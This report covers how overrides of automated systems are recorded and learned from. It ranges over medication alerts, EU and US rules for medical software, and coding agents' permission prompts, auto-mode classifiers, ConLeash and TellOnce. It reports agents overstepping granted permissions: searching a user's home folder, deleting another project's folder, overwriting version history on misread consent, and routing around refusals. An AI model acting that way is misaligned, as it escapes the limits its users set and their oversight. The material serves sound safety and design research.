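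The report's discussion of the new procedure gives no figures for how many wrong entries the procedure has caught, how long reviews take or how often it pauses enforcement against harmful images. In the same report, under a recommendation about hate speech, Meta said it had launched the first version of a system for measuring the accuracy of its enforcement and promised to share performance data with the Board as that system matures.

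## Medication alerts: clinicians' overrides and the rules on updating medical software

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of possible problems, such as an allergy or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors override most of these warnings. As with the appeals over Facebook's police cartoon, each override usually applies only to the case at hand, and the same warning appears at the next similar order. But a Facebook reviewer who restored a post had examined it, while a doctor who dismisses a warning may not have read it. A high override rate is therefore harder to interpret than a high rate of successful appeals.

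### How an alert works

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software there checks each medication order against a database of rules, which an outside company updates every week. The rules cover the patient's age, allergies and kidney function, the dose, and interactions between drugs. If an order breaks a rule, the doctor sees a warning before confirming the order. Between August 2019 and June 2020, doctors placed 374,133 medication orders and the software raised 39,286 alerts, about one for every ten orders.

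These alerts are passive. They appear as text beside the order, and the doctor can override them by carrying on. An active alert opens a window, and the doctor must click a button or give a reason before continuing. In either design, the override normally lets one order through and leaves the rule unchanged.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. That share depended heavily on the type of alert. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts and at most 57% for alerts about older patients.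 Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm.

Three studies show how far the results can differ:

| Study | Alerts | Share overridden | Cases reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 20 often-overridden drug alerts, emergency department | 92.9% | 382 alerts | 92.4% of responses |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 496 overrides | 68.2% of overrides |
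| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 289 overrides | 29.4% of overrides |

None of these samples represents alerts in general. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, which the researchers expected to be less relevant. The drug-interaction study took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, at hospitals that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Reviewers in Seoul had moderate agreement on whether an alert was relevant and only fair agreement on whether the doctor had responded well.

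### Bad alerts and tired clinicians

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are bad. If a rule warns about a dose that is normal for the patient's illness, doctors should ignore the warning and the hospital should change the rule. The Seoul results support this reading, since reviewers found only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant.

Frequent overrides may also mean that clinicians are tired of alerts. After dismissing dozens of useless warnings, a doctor may dismiss the next one without reading it, much as people can start approving coding agents' actions out of habit. The Seoul results also support this reading. Doctors responded appropriately 92.4% of the time, mainly because nearly all the alerts should have been ignored, but they wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

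The kidney study also fits the fatigue explanation. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the rest. This does not prove that repetition caused the difference, because the first group may have treated more patients whose kidney function hovered around a rule's threshold, a common reason for an appropriate override.

Both explanations can be true, and bad alerts probably cause some of the fatigue. But the explanations call for different responses. If software learned from the Seoul overrides that all 20 alerts were useless, that conclusion would be correct for most of the individual warnings, but the software would also silence the 13 relevant ones that doctors had heeded.

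The way a hospital records overrides also affects what it can learn from them. The Seoul log showed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as not. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of the others, so the log entry was almost useless for judging an alert's quality. Park and colleagues then read the patients' records and found that many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting these as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. On the corrected count, 4% of overridden alerts were relevant, compared with 48% of the remaining 27. A system that learned from the raw log would have treated most of those 155 overrides as agreement.

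### A proposal to learn from overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to train medical software. It compares overrides to the data that companies collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options, and the patient's later health gives some evidence about whether the choice was good.

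Each time the software made a recommendation, it would record the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, and what the clinician did instead. It would also record who the clinician was, how the organisation gets paid, and what happened to the patient later, such as a hospital stay within 90 days. Payment matters because a clinic that earns a fee for each visit has a reason to refer patients to specialists even when its own doctors could treat them.

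Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, and each type would change a different part of the system:

- The clinician knows something that the record lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine. Developers should add that kind of information to the patient data.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees. Only this type counts fully as evidence against the recommendation.
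- The clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act today. The software should ignore the override.
- A clinic rule requires something else, such as a specialist's approval. Developers should add the rule to the software's description of the clinic.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. The software should keep recommending the treatment and offer more help with it.

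Clinicians would not label their own overrides, so the software would have to estimate the probability of each type. It would base the estimate on the alternative the clinician chose, the clinician's past overrides, what colleagues did in similar cases, and any reason the clinician gave.

The last type is central to the proposal. Singh and colleagues describe a nurse practitioner who receives a recommendation to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission. He knows that guidelines support the drug but has never started a patient on one, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. If enough clinicians do the same, software that counts every override equally will treat these referrals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

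To prevent it, they give each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The model estimates a value *R* for every action. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* is then:

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [*R*(*a′*) − *R*(*r*)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the alternative is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 1 will prefer it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 will prefer it 57% of the time, which is close to chance. The software therefore gives less weight to the second clinician's choices during training.

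This prevents suppression only for some values of the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a κ of 0.2 and override a sound recommendation, while the other 15 have a κ of 0.9 and accept it. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the overrides have a total weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the recommendation survives. With β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 1, the overrides total 77 and the acceptances 43.5, so the software learns to drop it. Singh and colleagues require only that both constants be positive.

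A more serious weakness is that the software estimates a clinician's capability score from how well its current model predicts her choices. A doctor who often rightly disagrees with a faulty model will therefore get a lower score, and her overrides will count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity, and their remedy is to test the finished model on patient outcomes that were not used to train it. If the actions it recommends are associated with worse outcomes, engineers reject the model and train it again from different starting assumptions about capability.

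The paper reports no results from patients, and its authors describe validation as under way. They all list a company, Altitude, as their affiliation, and they developed the framework while working on a single live platform. They also argue that a platform collecting overrides from its first day gains a growing advantage over later ones, so they have a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the idea.

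### Outcomes are visible only for the treatment chosen

A hospital cannot observe how a patient would have done on a drug that her doctor rejected, just as a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Comparing her with patients who took the drug can be badly misleading, because doctors do not override recommendations at random.

Suppose software recommends a drug for 200 patients. For 100 of them, the drug lowers the chance of a hospital stay from 10% to 8%. The other 100 have a kidney problem that their doctors know about but their records don't mention, and the drug raises their chance from 20% to 40%. The doctors correctly prescribe the drug to the first group, where eight patients end up in hospital, and override the recommendation for the second, where 20 do. The overrides halved the second group's risk, but comparing the two groups' outcomes makes overrides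 appear to more than double it.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for statistical methods that compare patients with similar records. Such methods help when the record contains the reason for the difference. In the example, the reason is missing from the record, and overrides based on such missing information are among the most important to use when improving the software. A hospital could learn more by asking the doctor for the reason, or by randomly assigning treatments where doctors don't know which is better.

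The problem gets harder once the software changes. If it stops recommending referrals to cardiologists, clinicians can no longer accept or reject those recommendations, so the software gets no evidence that dropping them was wrong. Patients who needed a referral get worse, but the data do not connect this with the missing recommendation. Override rates may fall, which makes the system look successful. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back recommendations the model has come to rate poorly, and monitoring what the software has stopped recommending.

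### Changes between one order and the whole system

A hospital can let an override have a limited lasting effect without retraining anything. The reasons that clinicians give, which Poly and colleagues collected from the 23 studies, often indicate how far the change should reach:

| Clinician's reason | What it suggests | Change with a suitable scope |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has already tolerated this combination | The rule is sound, but this patient is an exception | Silence the alert for this patient until the dose or the patient's health changes |
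| The patient does not have this allergy | The record is wrong | Correct the record |
| Will monitor as recommended | The alert may have been useful | None |
| The alert is clinically irrelevant | The rule may be wrong for many patients | Send the rule for review |
| The software misread the prescription | The software has a fault | Repair the software |

The two most common reasons for overrides overall were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A system that treated every override as evidence against the alert would misinterpret both. The recorded reasons are also not fully reliable, since a tired doctor may click whichever is quickest. A passive system like the one in Seoul collects no reasons at all.

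Silencing an alert for one patient limits the damage if the doctor is wrong, but it needs an end date or a condition, because a patient who tolerated two drugs last year may have weaker kidneys now. Retiring an alert for everyone calls for stronger evidence. A committee could review a sample of overridden cases, as the researchers in Seoul did, and might then narrow the rule instead of deleting it. A hospital that does retire the alert can keep the rule running in the background without showing warnings, so that staff can check from time to time whether patients who would have triggered it are coming to harm.

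In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested a system that separates overriding a decision from changing the model. Its users watch videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rate the quality of the movement. They then see a neural network's rating and accept or override it. Either choice settles the case without changing the model. To change how the system behaves, they can relabel the video or adjust a rule, such as the threshold for a normal range of motion. The software estimates how the change would affect its performance, and the user decides whether to commit it. An adjusted rule applies to one patient by default and works on top of the network without altering it.

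The study involved nine experienced therapists and 12 students or health workers with less experience of stroke rehabilitation. In the first part, every participant worked both with and without warnings that appeared when simple rules disagreed with the network. The warnings improved participants' overrides before anyone changed the network. With them, participants rejected 62% of the network's wrong ratings, up from 42%, and also accepted more of its correct ones.

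In the second part, all participants saw the projected change in performance before committing an edit. In one condition, they also saw a map of how the edit would regroup similar cases. Edits made with the map improved performance for the patient concerned by 36.4%, compared with 11.5% without it. But when the researchers pooled feedback across patients, edits made with the map lowered performance by 5.1%, while edits made without the map raised performance by 2.4%. Changes that fitted one patient more closely seem to have suited the others less well, which is a good reason to keep an edit local until someone has tested it more widely.

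Lee and Teo measured these effects offline, using recordings from 15 stroke survivors and ten healthy people, so the study does not show how such edits would affect care. Both conditions included the performance estimate, so the study also did not compare a preview with no preview. The results support the richer preview for local edits and show that even a careful user with a preview can make a change that is bad for other patients.

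### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a system and when to override it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions by the person and the software together.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an article about the research, gives the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic model for her older patients. An update improves the model overall but introduces new mistakes for those patients. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them older, and her own diagnoses are right 95% of the time. The old model is right for 190 of the older patients and 720 of the younger ones, or 91% overall. She accepts its diagnoses for older patients and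 overrides it with her own for the rest, so 950 patients get the right diagnosis.

The new model is right for 184 older patients and 796 younger ones, or 98% overall. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she accepts the model's six additional errors among older patients and gains nothing from its improvement among younger ones, so the number of right diagnoses falls from 950 to 944. If she knew how the model had changed, she could accept its diagnoses for younger patients and rely on herself for older ones, and 986 would be right.

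Bansal and colleagues tested this with people working on a simulated assembly line, not with clinicians. Partway through, the researchers replaced the model with a more accurate one that made errors where the old model had been right, and the teams' performance fell. An update that avoided such new errors let people benefit from the better model.

The researchers call an update compatible if the new model remains right wherever the old one was right. They add a penalty to the training objective for errors that the old model did not make. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can lower its accuracy. On data from three high-stakes fields, engineers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they demanded more compatibility.

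A later paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored the penalty to each user, because an error matters more to someone who regularly sees the cases it affects. In one test the gains ranged from about 4% for some groups of users to 60% for another. The drawback of tailoring in a hospital is that two doctors could receive different advice about the same patient.

Compatibility matters especially for software that learns from overrides, because such software changes often. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the recommendation model every month. Each update could fix errors that clinicians had learned to catch and introduce others that they do not expect. If an override applies to only one order, the software does not change, so the doctor at least still knows its weaknesses.

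### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article guarantees the one-off override but neither requires nor forbids the system to learn from it.

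Article 15 applies to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a system might stop recommending referrals and then learn from records in which few patients receive one. Its provider would need to detect and correct the loop, perhaps with the checks on dropped recommendations that Singh and colleagues suggest.

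Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. A provider could therefore document how overrides may adjust an alert's threshold, within what limits and after what tests. If overrides led the system to recommend treatments that the documentation did not cover, the provider could need a new assessment.

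These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, postponed them. It moved the date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

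Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new regulation clarifies the article's scope. Adding a feature that learns from overrides could end the exemption. A traditional alert system that only applies rules written by people probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such software.

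### What US law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application instead. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again for each one.

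FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that such a plan describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also specify whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will apply to every copy of the device or differ between sites. Software that learned from overrides at one hospital would therefore need a plan for local changes, with tests that each new version must pass. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

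The plan governs changes to the device and, unlike Article 14, does not give clinicians a right to override it. A doctor who rejects one recommendation does not trigger the plan, but a manufacturer that retrains the device on a thousand rejections may. Many medication alerts need no plan, because US law does not treat software as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital can therefore often retire or rewrite a simple drug-interaction alert without asking the FDA.

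## Coding agents' permission prompts: "allow once" and "always allow"

A coding agent uses a language model to carry out software tasks that a developer describes in plain language. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Before a step that could do damage, the software around the model may pause and ask for permission. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed.

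A developer who answers a coding agent's permission prompt can settle every similar request for months, whereas a doctor who overrides a medication alert normally lets one order through. Answering "no" overrides what the agent was about to do, and answering "yes" overrides the software's pause. A developer who answers "yes" often also chooses how far the permission extends.

### What one click can cover

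The permission prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the proposed command and a short list of answers. For "npm test", which runs a project's tests, the developer can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and switch to an automatic mode with fewer prompts. The developer can also approve it and choose "don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so this answer also covers variations on the command.

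Anthropic's documentation gives the scope and duration of most answers below. The last row describes a permission that many agents offer for outside tools, such as email or file search.

| Answer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The action shown | That action only |
| Allow file edits | Later file edits | Until the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Commands that fit the saved pattern, anywhere in the project | Until someone deletes the rule |
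| "Always Allow" for a connected tool | Every use of the tool, whatever the file or recipient | Until someone revokes it |

Claude Code saves a lasting permission for a shell command as an allow rule in a settings file. A rule for "git log *" lets the agent read a project's history, while "git *" lets it run any command in git, the program that stores the project's versions. Claude Code offers the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. The software around the model enforces these rules, whereas the corrections of style and method that some agents keep in memory depend on the model following them.

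### A file search that leaves its folder

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search the folder /project/sales/ for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow" for the search tool. Later in the task, the agent uses the same tool to search /home/, which holds the user's own files. The software does not ask again because it recorded only the tool's name. If the user has also permanently allowed the email tool, the agent can send out whatever it found.

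Tying the permission to one project may not help. In some products, this only determines when the permission is active. The user agreed to one search in one folder, but while the agent is working on the sales project, the search tool can still look anywhere on the computer. A permission for a file tool can also cover both listing and deleting files.

### How often people approve

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts without reviewing them. The figures are Anthropic's own, from an August announcement that argued for replacing most of the prompts with automatic review.

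This is plausible, but the two rates measure different decisions. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, while rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, since the option reads "No, keep planning". The 97% therefore doesn't show how many approvals were careless.

Users' settings are more direct evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits about as much. It also found that 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines two very different choices, because permanently allowing a project's tests to run is far less risky than turning off all prompts.

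### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered prompts.

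143 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The share stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic tested the classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but missed six that testers had stopped.

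The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her company's database. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more alert, or more confident that nothing bad could happen. The fall from 17% to 5% might also be partly because people who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

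The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This is less of a concern because Anthropic's earlier account of the feature, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a separate test in which the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees.

Developers working on their own projects may therefore catch dangerous commands at a different rate than the testers did. But even if they caught them at four times the testers' rate, they would still approve almost half of them.

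### What automatic mode does with broad rules

In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, later versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode on every plan. In automatic mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

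Existing allow rules created a problem because commands that match them never reach the classifier. Claude Code keeps narrow rules in force, such as one for running a code formatter, but suspends rules that would let the agent run any code, such as one allowing every Python command. The settings file stays unchanged, and the suspended rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

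Restoring a user's permissions when they return to manual mode preserves their choices and makes automatic mode easy to try. However, a user who allowed every Python command months ago just to stop the prompts gets that permission back without being asked again.

The classifier also has to determine how far a user's permission extends. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the version history. Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern", but in another case the classifier treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one.

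### ConLeash: turning a click into a bounded rule

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and stores more than the name of the tool. It describes each request by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A permission has the same four parts. A new request *r* falls within a permission *p* only if every part does:

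source(*r*) ⊑ source(*p*), destination(*r*) ⊑ destination(*p*), sensitivity(*r*) ⊑ sensitivity(*p*), effects(*r*) ⊑ effects(*p*)

The sign ⊑ means "is no broader than". A file is narrower than the folder that contains it, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write.

Suppose the user in the sales example allows the agent to read ordinary files in /project/sales/. The agent can then search another price list in that folder without a new prompt, because the search meets all four conditions. Searching /home/ fails the first condition and deleting an old price list fails the fourth, so ConLeash prompts the user again in both cases. For email, its options specify both the files and the recipient, so permission to send a brochure to one customer doesn't cover sending a contract to someone else.

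A rule that covered only the exact request would rarely apply again, because agents seldom repeat themselves exactly. ConLeash therefore also offers the user a few broader rules. If the agent wants to read a source file, for example, the user might allow that file, its folder or the folder containing that one. ConLeash stores the answer as a rule. Users can also set absolute limits in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. A language model translates these limits into rules that no later permission can override.

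The researchers compared ConLeash with a conventional interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Sixteen people completed three tasks with each interface. Participants chose a bounded lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unbounded one in 13.3% of their decisions with the conventional interface. With ConLeash, existing permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's tool requests, so participants saw no prompts for those requests.

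Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. The results suggest that people will grant lasting permissions more readily when those permissions have limits. They don't show that participants chose the right limits, and someone in a hurry could still pick the widest option. But even the widest option doesn't cover every request, and requests it doesn't cover trigger a new prompt.

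Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 requests that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, while Claude Code's automatic mode caught six. In one session, automatic mode let an agent working on one project delete a folder in another, treating the deletion as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the requests using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Automatic mode looks for dangerous actions, and a request can go beyond an earlier permission without being harmful.

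ConLeash uses a language model to describe each request, which took 4.69 seconds on average, and the description was sometimes wrong. It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so the permission to search the sales folder would remain after the agent had answered the customer.

### Why repeated approval is weak evidence

An agent could learn from past answers and stop prompting for a kind of command that a developer has already approved, say, ten times. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be cautious about this. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

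Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said he would not read anything if he had three hours left to deliver some code. Volunteers reported all of this themselves, and the researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. They conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves be taken to mean that the user wants the same decision in future.

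A hypothetical calculation shows how little repeated approvals may reveal about what a developer wants. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she would object to a certain kind of command if she thought about it. She approves 99% of requests she has no objection to and 86.4% of those she would object to, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. If she judges each request separately, five approvals in a row raise the chance that she has no objection from 50% to 66%. If she is as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts, and approves 95% of the requests she would object to, the chance rises to 55%. A run of approvals may mostly reflect her state of mind, as with the loan officer who approves everybody on a tired shift.

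A refusal is much stronger evidence. At the testers' overall rate, one refusal raises the chance that she objects from 50% to 93%, because she would rarely refuse a command she found acceptable.

### Rules that people write in advance

People could instead decide what to allow before the agent starts work, when they have no deadline or queue of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

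One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions that a model did not approve automatically. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The 35 people in the rule-writing group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group helped by a model. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 actions beyond the tasks that went ahead under the written rules, users had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

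Most of the rules therefore only postponed the decision. This was partly because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, even though every use of it in the simulation went beyond the tasks. They could not know which actions were coming. Later, 17 of the 35 approved at least one action that they had said the assistant should never take.

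The study can't show why this group approved more of the actions it saw. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar for the randomly assigned participants alone.

Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in users' answers and propose narrower rules for them to confirm. After a user approves several messages to one person, the software might offer to stop asking about that person but keep asking about new recipients. Asking for confirmation is safer than changing the rule automatically. But a tired user may confirm the suggestion as carelessly as she approved the messages, so users might consider suggestions more carefully at the end of a session than in the middle.

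### Making a refusal last

Claude Code's prompt for a shell command includes "Yes, and don't ask again", which grants lasting permission in one click, but no "No, and never ask again". To make a refusal last, the user has to add a deny rule in the settings. A user can also tell the agent "don't push until I review", so that it doesn't upload its changes yet. In automatic mode the classifier will enforce this, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that the limit can disappear if the software removes that message when it condenses a long conversation. A lasting refusal therefore takes more work than a lasting permission, even though a refusal is usually the clearer sign of what the user wants.

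It can still be unclear how far a refusal should extend. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking but continued the task. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had set. Trying another approach is often useful, for example when the agent can finish the task without a sensitive file. But a user who refuses access to a password file may mean only that the agent shouldn't open that file, or that it shouldn't do anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean.

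If a user selects "No" at a Claude Code permission prompt and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues. If the user adds no comment in the main conversation, the agent stops and waits. In automatic mode, the software tells a blocked agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block, but this works only if the agent follows the instruction.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is narrower. For example, if a user denies every command for a cloud service, a rule that allows one harmless command for that service has no effect. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses prompts.

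This priority makes sense because a refusal that is too broad stops useful work, so the user soon notices it, while a permission that is too broad causes no interruption and may go unnoticed until the agent does damage. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. Claude Code users can delete old permissions from a list, but they have to remember to check it.

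Even a deny rule blocks only the forms of a command that it matches, and Anthropic warns that such a rule does not reliably block the program itself. For a firm limit, the company recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach. If the sandbox blocks access to the home directory, the agent can't search that directory with any command.

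## Coding agents that store users' corrections as rules

A permission rule determines which commands a coding agent may run. Users also correct how an agent works, and they may want those corrections to last too. Suppose a developer finds old logs and test scripts in her project and tells the agent, "You've left temporary files behind again. Delete them before you finish." A week later, while debugging, she says, "Keep the temporary files this time, I need the logs." She wants the agent to delete temporary files in every task except this one. If the agent doesn't store the first correction, she has to repeat it in each new session, but if it also stores the second as a rule, the files will pile up again.

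Several recent systems store such corrections outside the model, without retraining it, and supply them to the agent in later sessions.

### How TellOnce turns a remark into a rule

*TellOnce* describes software that works alongside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The software uses a separate language model to check each message for signs of a correction, and it treats uncertain cases as corrections. It then reads the recent conversation to identify what the user is referring to. For the remark about leftover files, it would identify what the developer objects to, what she still accepts and what she wants in future. It must quote her exact words to support any rule it proposes.

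The software also has to determine how broadly the correction applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to one task, so it creates no rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the whole project, even if the user says it only once. If the meaning or scope is unclear, the software looks for relevant excerpts from earlier in the session and tries once more to interpret the correction. If it is still unclear, the software stores nothing.

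Each stored rule records the behaviour, its scope, and any conditions and exceptions. The software compares a new correction with the existing rules before adding anything. If the developer later says, "From now on, keep the logs but delete the rest," the software should add this exception to the cleanup rule rather than store a second, conflicting rule. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

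Suppose an agent has stored a user's correction as a rule to delete temporary files, and she later says, "Keep the temporary files this time." Her current instruction takes precedence, so the agent should leave the files in place. The rule doesn't change, and it applies again in the next task.

TellOnce also prepares a check for each rule where possible. Ordinary code can enforce a word limit, but deciding whether a file is temporary takes judgement, so a language model would inspect the finished project. Before using a check, the software tries it on three to nine made-up examples, which a separate call to the model labels without being given the expected answers. If no check proves reliable, a clear rule remains as written guidance. An ambiguous rule stays inactive and is never shown to the agent.

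A check can block an action or send work back for revision, up to three times for each user message. The agent can dispute a finding. If a check wrongly objected to the files the developer wanted to keep, the agent could point to her request. A successful dispute applies only to that piece of work and leaves the rule unchanged.

### Inferring scope from a user's words

The researchers tested how well the software distinguishes lasting instructions from temporary ones, using the 192 instructions mentioned earlier. They took 24 behaviours that users had repeatedly corrected and phrased each in eight ways. The software stored 113 of the 120 instructions that should last, none of the 48 meant for a single task, and none of the 24 that left it unclear when the rule should apply.

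Its mistakes about what to store were therefore all failures to store a rule, which meant the user had to repeat a correction. This is usually better than storing a rule she never wanted, which may affect her work for weeks before she traces the cause. But storing no unwanted rules in 72 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. The result also depends on which model reads the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 refrained from storing a rule in only 18 of the 24 unclear cases.

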